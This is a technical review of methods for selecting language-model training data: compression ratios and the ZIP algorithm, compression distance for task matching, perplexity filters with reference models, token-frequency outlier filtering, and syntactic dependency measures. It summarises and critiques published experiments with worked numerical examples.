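"Entropy Law: The Story Behind Data Compression and LLM Performance" starts by assuming that a model's performance Z depends on four quantities: the compression ratio R of the training set, the training loss L, the consistency C of the data (whether similar questions have compatible answers) and the average quality Q of the samples.

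Z ∝ f(R, L, C, Q)

The loss itself depends on R and C, since repetitive or consistent data are easier to learn. Anyone who knows R and L can therefore work out C, so C can drop out of the formula. If a selection method doesn't change the average quality, Q is a constant and drops out too:

Z ∝ h′(R, L)

They call this relationship the entropy law and deduce from it that, with consistency also held constant, a higher ratio usually means a worse model. They also deduce that if two datasets have the same ratio, the one with the higher loss is less consistent and will probably produce the worse model.

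The formulas show only which quantities matter. Because f and h′ are unspecified functions, the direction of the effect has to come from experiments. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about Q, since random strings have a very low compression ratio too.

### The ZIP selection algorithm

Finding the subset with the lowest ratio would require compressing every possible subset. Yin and colleagues instead propose an algorithm called ZIP, which builds up a subset in batches of 100:

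1. Compress every sample on its own and store its ratio as its score.
2. Take the 10,000 samples with the lowest scores among those not yet selected.
3. Add each of them in turn to the set selected so far, compress the whole, and store the result as that sample's new score. Keep the 200 samples with the lowest scores.
4. Start an empty batch. Compress the batch together with each of the 200 samples, and move the sample that gives the lowest ratio into the batch. Repeat until the batch holds 100 samples.
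5. Add the batch to the selected set and go back to step 2, until the set is large enough.

Step 3 should exclude samples that resemble earlier choices, and step 4 should exclude samples that resemble each other. How well this works depends on the compressor. The paper's example is DEFLATE, the format inside gzip. A sample of 500 tokens is about 2 kilobytes, so DEFLATE's 32-kilobyte window holds around 16 samples. If the new sample goes at the end of the set, DEFLATE can compare it with only the last 16 or so, even when the set contains thousands.

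For their main test, Yin and colleagues used a pool of 300,000 samples from three collections of instructions and dialogues, WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat. ZIP selected 10,000 of them, and the rival methods selected samples until they reached the same number of tokens. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on each selection and tested them on MT-bench, in which a language model grades answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. With Mistral, ZIP scored 7.08, random selection 6.85 and the best rival 6.91. With Llama, the scores were 7.28, 7.16 and 7.18. ZIP also scored higher than random selection, 7.42 against 7.33, when the team used it to select pairs of better and worse answers for a later stage of training.

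These differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Sample length might also explain them. ZIP's samples averaged 543 tokens in the Mistral test, against 976 for random selection, as one would expect from a method that starts by ranking samples on their individual ratios. Because the token count was fixed, ZIP's model was trained on about 1.8 times as many separate examples, which might help by itself.

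The same problem affects the curves that the team fitted to show the entropy law. Each curve is fitted to the handful of selection methods in the comparison, three of which, including random selection, had similar ratios and scores. SuperFiltering and DEITA did worse than ZIP, but they also selected the longest samples, about three to four times as long as ZIP's, so the curves can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of length.

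Their last evidence comes from five successive versions of a training set used in practical model development. The ratio fell from the first version to the fourth as performance rose. In the fifth version, the ratio and the loss both rose, and the model was worse. They published only the order of the results, not the numbers, for confidentiality.

### Later tests of ZIP

Two other groups have since compared ZIP with random selection, giving each method 10,000 samples regardless of length. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used two much larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million samples, and the English part of WildChat, with about 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Xia's group repeated the random selection five times. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three smaller pools and averaged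 over five training runs per method. Both groups tested the models on reasoning, knowledge and programming, and Xia's group also tested how well they follow instructions.

| Test | Pool | Model | Random | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | OpenHermes 2.5 | Qwen2-7B | 58.11 | 58.76 |
| | OpenHermes 2.5 | Llama-3-8B | 53.00 | 52.89 |
| | WildChat | Qwen2-7B | 59.16 | 60.50 |
| | WildChat | Llama-3-8B | 53.35 | 54.59 |
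| Li and colleagues | Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama-3-8B | 46.06 | 46.73 |
| | Alpaca-GPT4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.76 | 67.90 |
| | WizardLM | Llama-3-8B | 48.03 | 45.94 |
| | WizardLM | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.74 | 64.53 |
| | CoT | Llama-3-8B | 38.65 | 42.87 |
| | CoT | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.13 | 60.73 |

ZIP beat the random average in seven of the ten comparisons, usually by about a point. Two of its three losses were on WizardLM, one of the collections in the original pool, so the choice of pool can reverse the result.

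Xia and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested, including ZIP, was significantly better than random selection (p-values for ZIP ranged from 0.31 to 0.55). But their significance test combines scores of around 40 on some tasks with scores of around 80 on others, and this spread would hide an improvement of one point. On WildChat, ZIP scored higher than all five random selections with both models, which suggests a small real effect there. On OpenHermes, its scores fell within the range of the random selections.

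They also tried a much simpler method, which groups similar samples and favors those with the most tokens in each group. With Llama, this scored 56.23 on OpenHermes and 55.51 on WildChat, higher than ZIP on both. The best method for Llama therefore had nearly the opposite preference to ZIP, which favors short samples. However, when the number of samples is fixed, choosing longer ones also increases the amount of training text.

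### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The entropy law assumes that average quality stays the same whatever the selection method picks. That is reasonable for a pool of edited instructions and answers. But in a raw web crawl, the documents with the lowest ratios include encoded images, serial numbers and garbled text, so selecting for low ratios would pick a lot of junk. Some repetition of common phrases and facts may also help pretraining teach the language itself.

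The ZIP algorithm would also be too slow for a web crawl. Xia and colleagues needed about seven days to select 50,000 samples with it. At that pace, selecting a billion web pages would take around 380 years, and in practice longer, because each round compresses a larger set. Only ZIP's first step, which computes a compression ratio for each document separately, is practical for a crawl, and it doesn't measure repetition between documents.

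There is little published evidence on whether such a simple cut-off helps. A summary of experiments by Marin, an open project for training language models, lists a filter based on compression ratios from LZ4, a fast compressor that skips Huffman coding. The summary mentions improvements on various benchmarks but gives no numbers, and it carries a warning that a language model wrote it and that readers should verify it. Pandey reports hearing from researchers at leading AI companies that they already use compression algorithms to filter training data, but also gives no results. *Beyond Random Sampling* uses compression ratio to order pretraining documents rather than to remove any.

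"Compression" can also refer to a language model's prediction loss. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) selects pretraining data by what it calls compression efficiency, with six Llama models as the compressors. The method selects documents on which the models' ranking by compression matches their ranking on downstream tasks. It gives a repetitive page no particular advantage or disadvantage.

### Compressibility and scaling laws

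The Chinchilla scaling law recommends increasing model size and training data in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. The law was derived mainly from web text, so Pandey used gzip to study whether the best division of the budget between the two depends on how complex the data are.

Pandey controlled complexity by generating artificial languages from probabilistic grammars. A probabilistic grammar lists rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and gives each alternative a probability. The simplest grammar had 3 categories and 20 words, and the most complex had 100 categories and 2,000 words. The median gzip ratio fell steadily from 9.1 for the simplest to 1.6 for the most complex. All documents had the same number of tokens, so length could not distort the comparison.

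Pandey then trained models of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100,000 and 100 million tokens from each language, and fitted the same kind of formula for the loss as in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, but without data quality:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, respectively, and so how to divide a compute budget between them. If compute is proportional to N × D, the best number of parameters is proportional to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β).

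Text that is harder to compress calls for more data relative to parameters. For the most compressible language, the fit gave α = 1.053 and β = 1.307, so the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.55. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many tokens. For the least compressible language, α was 0.559 and β was 0.140, which gives a power of 0.20, or 1.6 times as many parameters and 6.3 times as many tokens.

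The shift remained when Pandey held the vocabulary at 300 words and varied the rest of the grammar, so the larger vocabularies of the complex grammars can't fully explain it. When the grammars differed but had similar gzip ratios, the fitted values hardly changed.

Some of the fits are implausible, however. E should be positive because a prediction loss can't fall below zero, yet four of the five published values are negative, and one is −1,693. The formula may still describe the losses within the range of the experiment, but extrapolating it to much larger models would be risky.

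For natural text, Pandey showed only that code compresses better than prose, and that in early training runs on HTML, C and Python, the less compressible languages needed slightly more computing. From this, Pandey made a rough estimate that StarCoder, a code model, could have reached the same performance with 24% less computing, but did not test it. Pandey also states that the scaling results cover only artificial languages.

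Even if these results hold for natural text, they don't show which documents to keep. Pandey measured each model's loss on the kind of text it had trained on, and compressible text gives a low loss because it is easy to predict.

### Selecting text that resembles a target task

Compression can also measure how similar two texts are. If they share many strings, a compressor needs less space for them together than separately. *ZIP-FIT* (Obbad, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to select fine-tuning data for a particular task. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to ZIP, and its aim is almost the reverse, because it looks for samples that repeat material from the target task's examples.

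With C(x) as the compressed size of text x, and xy as the two texts joined together, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose a candidate compresses to 400 bytes and a target example to 500. If the two together compress to 650 bytes, the distance is (650 − 400)/500, or 0.5. If they have little in common and together compress to 880 bytes, the distance is 0.96. ZIP-FIT averages the distance over all the target examples, subtracts the result from 1 to get an alignment score, and keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

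The formula favors candidates about as long as the target examples. Two texts compressed together take up at least about as much space as the larger one compressed alone, so the alignment score can't be much higher than the smaller compressed size divided by the larger. A candidate with ten times the compressed size of the target examples can't score much above 0.1, however relevant it is. Developers can reduce this effect by cutting long documents into pieces before scoring them.

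Obbad and colleagues tested ZIP-FIT on translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and on writing Python code. The Lean task had about 185,000 candidate texts, including formal proofs, web pages and Wikipedia articles. They compared ZIP-FIT with DSIR, which matches the frequencies of words and word pairs to those of the target, and with D4, which removes near-duplicates and selects for variety. ZIP-FIT reached a lower loss on the target task than both, for every model and amount of data they report. It also reached its lowest loss up to 62.8% faster than DSIR on Lean and up to 85.1% faster than the other methods on Python.

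D4 is a weak baseline here because it ignores the target task, so DSIR is the fairer comparison. The candidate texts were also a mix of obviously relevant and obviously irrelevant ones, which makes selection easier than it would be within a single large crawl. Because gzip matches exact strings, the method will miss a passage that makes the same point in different words, as the team acknowledges. The method suits code and formal proofs well because they reuse the same keywords and constructions.

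They also tried other compressors and reported that LZ4 worked better than gzip, with 12.19% of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark solved, compared with 11.58%. They suggest that stronger compression can remove subtle but important patterns. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the results differ by one solved problem (20 compared with 19), which is no reason to prefer either compressor.

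## Scoring documents by perplexity under a reference model

Unlike gzip, a reference model can recognize fluent text that contains no repetition. The usual score is perplexity:

PPL(x₁ … xₙ) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Each token's loss is its negative log probability, and the exponential undoes the logarithm, so perplexity equals the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

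Suppose a reference model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. In bits, the tokens' negative log probabilities are 1, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2 per token, and 2² is again 4. The model predicts this text as well as guessing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

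Seo and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which gives 1/4 for this text and assigns higher scores to more predictable texts. A developer who copied that version and kept the low-scoring pages would keep the least predictable ones. Seo and colleagues' own filter removes both ends of the ranking, so the error shouldn't affect their results. The logarithm and the exponential also need the same base. Raising 2 to a loss in natural logarithms gives 2.61 here instead of 4. This doesn't change the ranking of documents, but published cut-offs no longer apply.

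The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the bits per token, 2 in this example. If the four tokens cover 16 bytes, the text averages 8 bits / 16 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte.

### How tokenizers, length and repetition shift the score

Suppose a second model uses a tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary, which splits the same 16 bytes into eight tokens. If this model also encodes the whole text in 8 bits, it predicts the text as well as the first model, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Both models use 0.5 bits per byte.

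The same thing happens inside a single pool, because code has more tokens per byte than web text. If the model's loss were exactly 1 bit per byte on both, then with Gopher's tokenizer the web text would have a perplexity of 21 and the code 4.2. A ranking by perplexity would put all the code at the low end, although the model predicts both equally well per byte.

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the first tokens of a text have little context before them, which makes them hard to predict, and they make up more of the average in a short text. Wang, Deng and colleagues scored 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles with the second-largest version of GPT-2 in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022). Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the scores became fairly stable only beyond about 100 tokens.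 Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 when joined.

Small formatting changes also affect perplexity. When Wang and colleagues deleted the last punctuation mark of each passage, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages dominate these averages (the standard deviation of the original scores was six times their mean), so a median would be a safer summary.

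Repetition has the most awkward effect, because it can make bad text score as fluent. A neural model can copy from earlier in the document, so a repeated line is easy to predict. Suppose a ten-token line takes 6 bits per token the first time, a perplexity of 64, and 0.5 bits per token each time it is repeated. If the line appears ten times, its 100 tokens take 105 bits in total, and the perplexity drops to about 2. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage 12 times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. With a single repeat, perplexity rose in only 2.4% of passages.

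More capable models have the same weakness. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored generated answers with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and found that incoherent answers could have low perplexity if they were repetitive enough. A developer who wants to keep low-perplexity text therefore first needs to filter out repetitive text with rules.

### Likeness to a trusted text

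The meaning of a page's perplexity score depends on the reference model's training data. The older approach is to train the model on text that the developer trusts, usually Wikipedia. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) at Facebook took this approach with 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it.

An n-gram model is essentially a table of counts. If the words "the capital of France" occur 1,000 times in the training text and "is" follows 300 times, the model gives "is" a probability of about 0.3. A sequence that never occurred still needs a nonzero probability, because a single zero would make the perplexity of the whole page infinite. The CCNet models therefore use Kneser-Ney smoothing, which takes a little probability from sequences in the table and redistributes it based on shorter sequences. These models use only the previous four tokens to predict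 the next one, so they can't learn a line from the page they are scoring. The tenth copy of a line gets the same probability as the second, so repetition hardly lowers the perplexity and doesn't raise it.

Wenzek and colleagues trained models for 48 languages and split the pages in each language by perplexity into three equal parts, called the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail. The perplexity cutoffs differ between languages because each language has its own model. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as the Gujarati one, and the team attributed differences in the spread of scores more to the amount of training text than to the quality of the web pages.

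Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the low-perplexity head, and keyword lists ended up in the high-perplexity tail. But the tail also held valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The team therefore labelled the pages and let users decide what to remove.

To test the ranking, they trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each part and tested them with analogies such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" In English, accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. In Polish, the figures were 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%. Questions about countries and capitals suit text that resembles an encyclopedia, although the English scores on grammatical analogies fell just as steeply. Word embeddings are also much simpler than language models, so these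 results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

A model of good text has trouble with bad text that is well written. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, give the example of an advertisement for online roulette, which got through because advertisers usually write politely. They replaced Wikipedia with research papers and textbook-style passages, then trained a second n-gram model on a million social media posts and about 776,000 spam messages. The combined score is

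score = α · z_good − (1 − α) · z_bad

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a page's perplexity exceeds the average under that model, α is 0.7, and lower scores are better. Suppose an advertisement and an article both have perplexity half a standard deviation below average under the good model. Under the bad model, the advertisement's perplexity is 1.5 standard deviations below average, so it scores −0.35 + 0.45 = 0.10. The article's is 1 standard deviation above average, so it scores −0.35 − 0.30 = −0.65 and ranks better.

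Kim and colleagues tested this on 211 million web pages already scored by an educational-quality classifier. When each method kept its best-scoring 30% of pages, the Wikipedia model retained 55% of the pages the classifier rated highly, the new good model 71%, and the pair of models 82%. Running both models took 65 minutes on one 128-core machine and cost $2.50. The team couldn't afford to train language models on the selected pages, so the test only measures agreement with the classifier. This gives a reference model trained on textbooks an advantage, because high scores go to educational text.

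### Typicality within the pool

The newer approach trains a small neural network on a random sample of the pool itself. A document's perplexity under this network measures how hard the document is to predict, so documents typical of the pool tend to score low.

A document can have low perplexity under a model trained on the pool being filtered and still be unlike Wikipedia. In a pool full of gambling spam, for example, "casino" might be one word in every 100, while in an encyclopedia it might be one in a million. A model based only on word frequencies would need 6.6 bits to encode the word if trained on the pool and 19.9 bits if trained on the encyclopedia. Fewer bits mean lower perplexity, so keeping the low-perplexity documents would preserve the spam with the first model and remove it with the second.

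If the reference model was trained on trusted text, the natural choice is to keep the documents with the lowest perplexity. If it was trained on the pool itself, there is a case for keeping the low, middle or high range. Low-perplexity text is clean but often formulaic, and a model may learn little from another copy of a website's terms of service. High-perplexity text contains more new material but also garbled pages. Keeping the middle avoids both extremes but risks removing anything unusual. At a retention rate of 30%, low selection keeps documents up to the 30th percentile of perplexity, middle selection keeps the 35th to the 65th, and high selection keeps the 70th and above.

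### Low, middle or high

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the three choices on 7.6 billion tokens from the May 2022 crawl, which they had already filtered with rules against repetition, special characters and toxic text. They joined the documents and split the result into 2,048-token pieces so that differences in length couldn't distort the scores. Their reference models had 124 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The smallest was trained on Common Crawl or Wikipedia, and the others were Cohere's own language models.

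For each ranking, they kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the pieces and trained a 124-million-parameter test model on them. Every test model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, which meant 4.4 passes over the full sample or nearly 15 passes over 30% of it.

Low selection did worst, and even worse with a larger reference model. Middle selection with the 52-billion-parameter model did best. Keeping half the data this way lowered the test model's perplexity on held-out text from the same crawl by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and keeping 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Selecting by perplexity also did better than random removal and two more elaborate scores: the size of a model's prediction errors early in its training, and the share of a passage that a model could reproduce word for word from its opening.

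The choice of reference model made a larger difference than the filtering. The best test model trained on text selected with the 52-billion-parameter reference model had 2.2% lower perplexity than the best one trained on text selected with the 124-million-parameter model. A small reference model trained on Wikipedia did 0.69% better than one of the same size trained on Common Crawl. In both cases the best selection was the middle 70%, which seems to conflict with CCNet's result that the text closest to Wikipedia was best. This may be partly because Marion and colleagues started from filtered text, which had already lost much of the high-perplexity junk. They also found that a reference model stopped about halfway through its training ranked the text almost as well as a fully trained one.

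They repeated the best method with test models of 1.5 billion parameters, and it improved held-out perplexity by up to 1.5%. Random removal sometimes beat the full sample at this size too. Since removing random text shouldn't improve the data, some of these differences may be noise.

The gains on benchmarks were less clear. The team fine-tuned the smaller test models on six classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Keeping the middle half raised accuracy from 65.4% to 66.0% at judging whether a sentence answers a question, but accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews barely changed, from 78.2% to 78.0%. At recognizing paraphrases, a model trained on a random 30% of the data reached 66.0%, higher than any model trained on text selected by perplexity.

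### How the pool's sources decide the result

In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024; published at the ICLR conference in 2025) tested the method on more than one kind of pool and judged it by downstream performance. They used a single reference model with 125 million parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens from the pool, to choose text for test models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The test models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount under the Chinchilla scaling law.

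One pool was the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as scientific papers, code and legal text. General web pages make up 15.6% of it. The other was Dolma, which is 81.3% Common Crawl text. The team tested the models on 33 tasks and rescaled each result so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. On a four-choice task, for example, 40% correct becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 points. The table gives the average for the 1-billion-parameter models when the filter kept half the text.

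| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Low perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| High perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Both pools held more text than the models needed, so training without a filter amounts to random selection. Selecting low-perplexity documents did worse than random selection on both pools. Selecting from the middle of the perplexity range worked best on Dolma but did slightly worse than random selection on the Pile, where selecting high-perplexity documents worked best. A developer who reuses a setting from one corpus on another can therefore get a worse model than with no filter. *AutoData* (2026) uses the middle band as its perplexity baseline, following the team's advice for corpora that are already heavily filtered.

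The best settings also helped the larger test models, which had 3 billion parameters, raising their average score from 18.63 to 20.67 on the Pile and from 19.20 to 19.79 on Dolma. The filtered models reached the unfiltered models' final scores in fewer training steps. For the larger models, the unfiltered run needed 1.45 times as many steps on the Pile and 1.14 times as many on Dolma.

The share of data kept mattered less than which end of the perplexity range it came from. Keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the data gave scores of 15.74, 15.62 and 14.28 on the Pile, and 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82 on Dolma. All six scores were higher than those from training without a filter.

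The mix of sources probably explains the different results. High selection on the Pile nearly doubled the share of text from its two main web collections and cut the shares of medical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and code to a third or less of what they had been. Code and technical text tend to have low perplexity per token, so high selection mostly replaced them with web pages. Much of the benefit may have come from this new mix, because most of the test questions concern general knowledge and everyday language. A developer could separate the effect of the mix from the effect of perplexity by filtering each source on its own and keeping the sources' shares constant.

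The swap also lowered the 3-billion-parameter models' average score on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic and algorithms, from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.40 to 3.30 on Dolma. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants a model for programming or mathematics.

Ranking code against other code by perplexity doesn't seem to help much either. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with an estimate of how useful each one is for particular programming tasks. The estimate hardly varied with perplexity, and the small differences were not consistent across benchmarks. Estimated usefulness rose steadily with perplexity for one benchmark, while for another, in Java, it was higher for samples with the lowest and highest perplexity than for those in the middle.

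The test models trained on filtered text answered more questions correctly but were worse at predicting held-out text from the original pool. Held-out perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma, while the benchmark average on the Pile rose from 13.73 to 15.62. This is expected because filtering changes the mix of text the model learns from, while the held-out text keeps the old mix. But it makes Marion and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because they chose their best method by held-out perplexity.

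### Longer training and smaller pools

Developers often train a model on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a larger one of the same ability. Ankner and colleagues therefore trained their 1-billion-parameter models on 130 billion tokens, five times the recommended amount. The benefit of filtering stayed about the same on the Pile, going from 1.89 points to 1.74, but shrank on Dolma from 1.51 to 0.84. Neither result matched their expectation that cleaner data would help more in a longer run.

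In tests with smaller pools, the model had to read the same text repeatedly. A filter that keeps half the text doubles the number of passes. Filtering still helped when the unfiltered pool would have needed two passes and the filtered one four, but not beyond that. With a budget of 26 billion tokens, filtering therefore helped as long as the raw pool held at least 13 billion. More than four passes over the same text added little with or without the filter, so the filtered text didn't stay useful for more passes than the unfiltered text.

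Mohri and colleagues tested other kinds of filter and trained for many more passes over the data, and their larger models eventually did best on the raw text. A perplexity filter is therefore most attractive when the pool of documents is much larger than the training budget.

### Counting tokens instead of running a model

To avoid the cost of a reference model, Seo and colleagues use a table of how often each token occurs in the pool:

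p(x) = occurrences of token x / all tokens in the pool

One filtering method estimates each token's probability, p(x), from its frequency in the document pool. For each document, it computes the mean of log p(x) and the standard deviation of p(x) over the tokens, then removes the documents farthest from the pool's median on either measure. The negative of the mean is the log-perplexity under a model that ignores context. The method is therefore close to an n-gram filter with n = 1, except that its counts come from the pool and it removes documents at both extremes.

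The method relies on sentences mixing frequent function words, such as "the" and "is", with much rarer content words, such as "president", in fairly steady proportions. Suppose each function word makes up 1% of the pool and each content word 0.001%. A text that alternates between them has a mean base-10 logarithm of −3.5 and a spread in frequency of about 0.005. A bare list of nouns has a mean of −5 and a spread of 0. A page of nothing but line breaks, if those also make up 1% of the pool, has a mean of −2 and a spread of 0. Both measures therefore distinguish the noun list and the line breaks from the sentence-like text.

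In a sample of Dolma, pages of line breaks and spaces fell at one extreme of the mean, and pages of foreign or special characters fell at the other. The outliers in spread were mostly lists of words without sentences.

To compare filters, the team took 6.3 billion tokens from Dolma, cut them into 512-token blocks, and used each filter to select about half. They trained test models with 137 million and 1.5 billion parameters for roughly two passes over the selected text. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks, on the same scale as those of Ankner and colleagues. DSIR and the fastText classifier both select text that resembles books and Wikipedia.

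| Filter | 137M model | 1.5B model | 1.5B model, symbolic tasks only | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 5.78 | 13.22 | – |
| fastText classifier | 5.39 | 7.09 | 11.93 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR | 5.60 | 7.56 | 12.67 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity, middle half | 5.26 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Token frequencies | 6.65 | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

Selecting text by token frequencies gave the highest average score at both model sizes. With the larger model, its lead over perplexity came entirely from language understanding (10.31 against 7.34) and symbolic tasks. Perplexity did slightly better on world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Most of the symbolic gap came from two tests, one on algorithms and one on completing sequences of brackets. On the bracket test, the model trained on text chosen by perplexity scored 0.6, and the one trained on unfiltered text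 scored 13.0.

All the scores are low because the models had so little training, and the paper gives no margins of error, so a one-point lead is weak evidence. But the team found the same ranking with a 3-billion-parameter model and with twice as much training. They also repeated the comparison on a pool of code. With the larger model, filtering by token frequencies scored 12.03 and filtering by perplexity scored 11.21. With the smaller model, the scores were 12.19 and 9.82, and perplexity did slightly worse than using no filter, which scored 10.15.

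Token counting was about 100 times faster than the perplexity method in elapsed time, less than the factor of 1,000 that the paper claims. Counting took 0.25 hours on 40 processors, while the perplexity method took 27 hours on eight GPUs, or 216 GPU-hours. Training the reference model took 160 of those GPU-hours, and a developer wouldn't have to repeat it for a larger pool. Token frequencies from 1% of the text took about a minute to compute and led to almost the same choice of outliers as frequencies from all of it.

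When each filter marked the most extreme 10% of 600,000 documents, mean frequency marked nearly half of the documents that perplexity marked, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The overlap with perplexity was smaller for the spread. Like other counts, token frequencies can't be used to detect a page whose words have been shuffled, but a neural model would give such a page a high perplexity.

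The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher when the filter used both the mean and the spread (9.20) than when it used only the mean (8.50) or only the spread (8.70). Switching to Llama 3's tokenizer raised the score to 9.39, while switching to that of T5, an older model with a smaller vocabulary, lowered it to 8.11. Keeping a quarter of the text instead of half lowered the score to 6.21, and keeping about four fifths lowered it to 8.79.

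Any filter that removes outliers can also remove unusual but valuable text. The team tested this by mixing questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark, into Dolma. When each filter kept the middle half of the pool, the token-frequency filter kept 63% of the questions and the perplexity filter only 29%. The team also inserted invented rare words into ordinary 512-token blocks. With six such words, every block stayed within the middle half, but with nine, a third of the blocks fell outside it. A technical article that uses a few unfamiliar terms should therefore be kept.

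The filter can remove most of the text in a language that makes up a small share of a mixed pool. Researchers added increasing amounts of Chinese Wikipedia text to English text from Dolma and marked the most extreme 10% of documents by mean token frequency. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English, the filter marked nearly all of it. Above 20%, it marked about a tenth of the Chinese text, the same as random removal would. As the Chinese share grows, Chinese tokens become more frequent, and the documents move toward the median. The effect was weaker for Turkish, probably because it shares an alphabet and many tokens with English. The filter marked 50% of the Turkish text at the smallest share and 13% when the two languages were equal in size.

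Seo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But how much a model can learn depends on the amount of text, while the filter considers only the text's share of the pool. If 1% of a 10-trillion-token pool is Chinese, that is 100 billion tokens, more than enough to learn from, yet the filter would still remove most of them. A developer can correct for this by including more of the text they want to keep when counting token frequencies. When the team counted tokens in an equal mix of Dolma and code, the symbolic score rose from 11.13 to 12.22 and the overall average from 9.20 to 9.48.

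## Measuring sentence structure and reading difficulty

Token frequencies ignore word order, and perplexity combines the effects of grammar, vocabulary and topic in one number. To measure grammar on its own, a developer needs a parser. The parser finds the main word of each sentence, usually a verb, and links every other word to the word it depends on. In "the dog slept", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "slept".

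### Dependency depth and distance

Dependency depth is the largest number of links between a sentence's main word and any other word in it. In "The dog that chased the cat slept", the longest chain runs from "slept" through "dog", "chased" and "cat" to "the", so the depth is 4. If an editor splits the sentence into "The dog chased the cat. It slept.", the facts stay the same, but the depths are 2 and 1, so the mean falls from 4 to 1.5.

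Dependency distance measures how far apart linked words stand. If a sentence has m links, and each link joins the words at positions i and j, then

mean dependency distance = (1/m) Σ |i − j|

The original sentence has six links. "Dog" is the second word and "slept" the seventh, so the link between them has a distance of 5. The others have distances of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the mean is 12/6, or 2. After the split, the mean over all five links is 1.2.

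A sentence's depth depends on where the count starts. *BabyLM Challenge* (Oba, Haga and colleagues, 2023) counts the main word as 0, as this report does, so "Hans told him what had happened" has a depth of 2. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) starts from an artificial root above the main word, which adds one to every sentence's depth.

The grammar scheme can matter much more. In Universal Dependencies, a widely used standard, every later item in a list depends on the first item. In the scheme behind spaCy's English parser, each item depends on the one before it. "She bought" followed by a list of ten fruits has a depth of 3 in Universal Dependencies and 10 in spaCy's scheme. A developer needs to know both conventions to reuse a published cut-off.

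Longer sentences also tend to be syntactically deeper. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a study of medieval Latin, reports correlations between sentence length and depth of 0.68 to 0.85 in six corpora, so length accounts for 46% to 72% of the variation in depth. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) likewise attributes the greater depth of machine-written dialogues to their longer utterances. Before running a parser, a developer should check whether mean sentence length would select much the same documents as syntactic depth.

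### The cost and errors of parsing

Parsing text takes hundreds of times as long as computing count-based measures. *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes running a grammar analyser over one full collection of learners' writing, which is small compared with a web crawl, as computationally demanding. A random sample is enough for profiling a corpus, but filtering requires parsing every document.

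Parsing errors are harder to avoid. *Data-Efficient Selection via Grammatical Complexity in Continual Pre-training of Domain-Specific LLMs* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracies above 90% for current dependency parsers. At 90% accuracy, a 20-word sentence would contain about two wrong links on average. A wrong link near the main word can move half the sentence up or down the tree.

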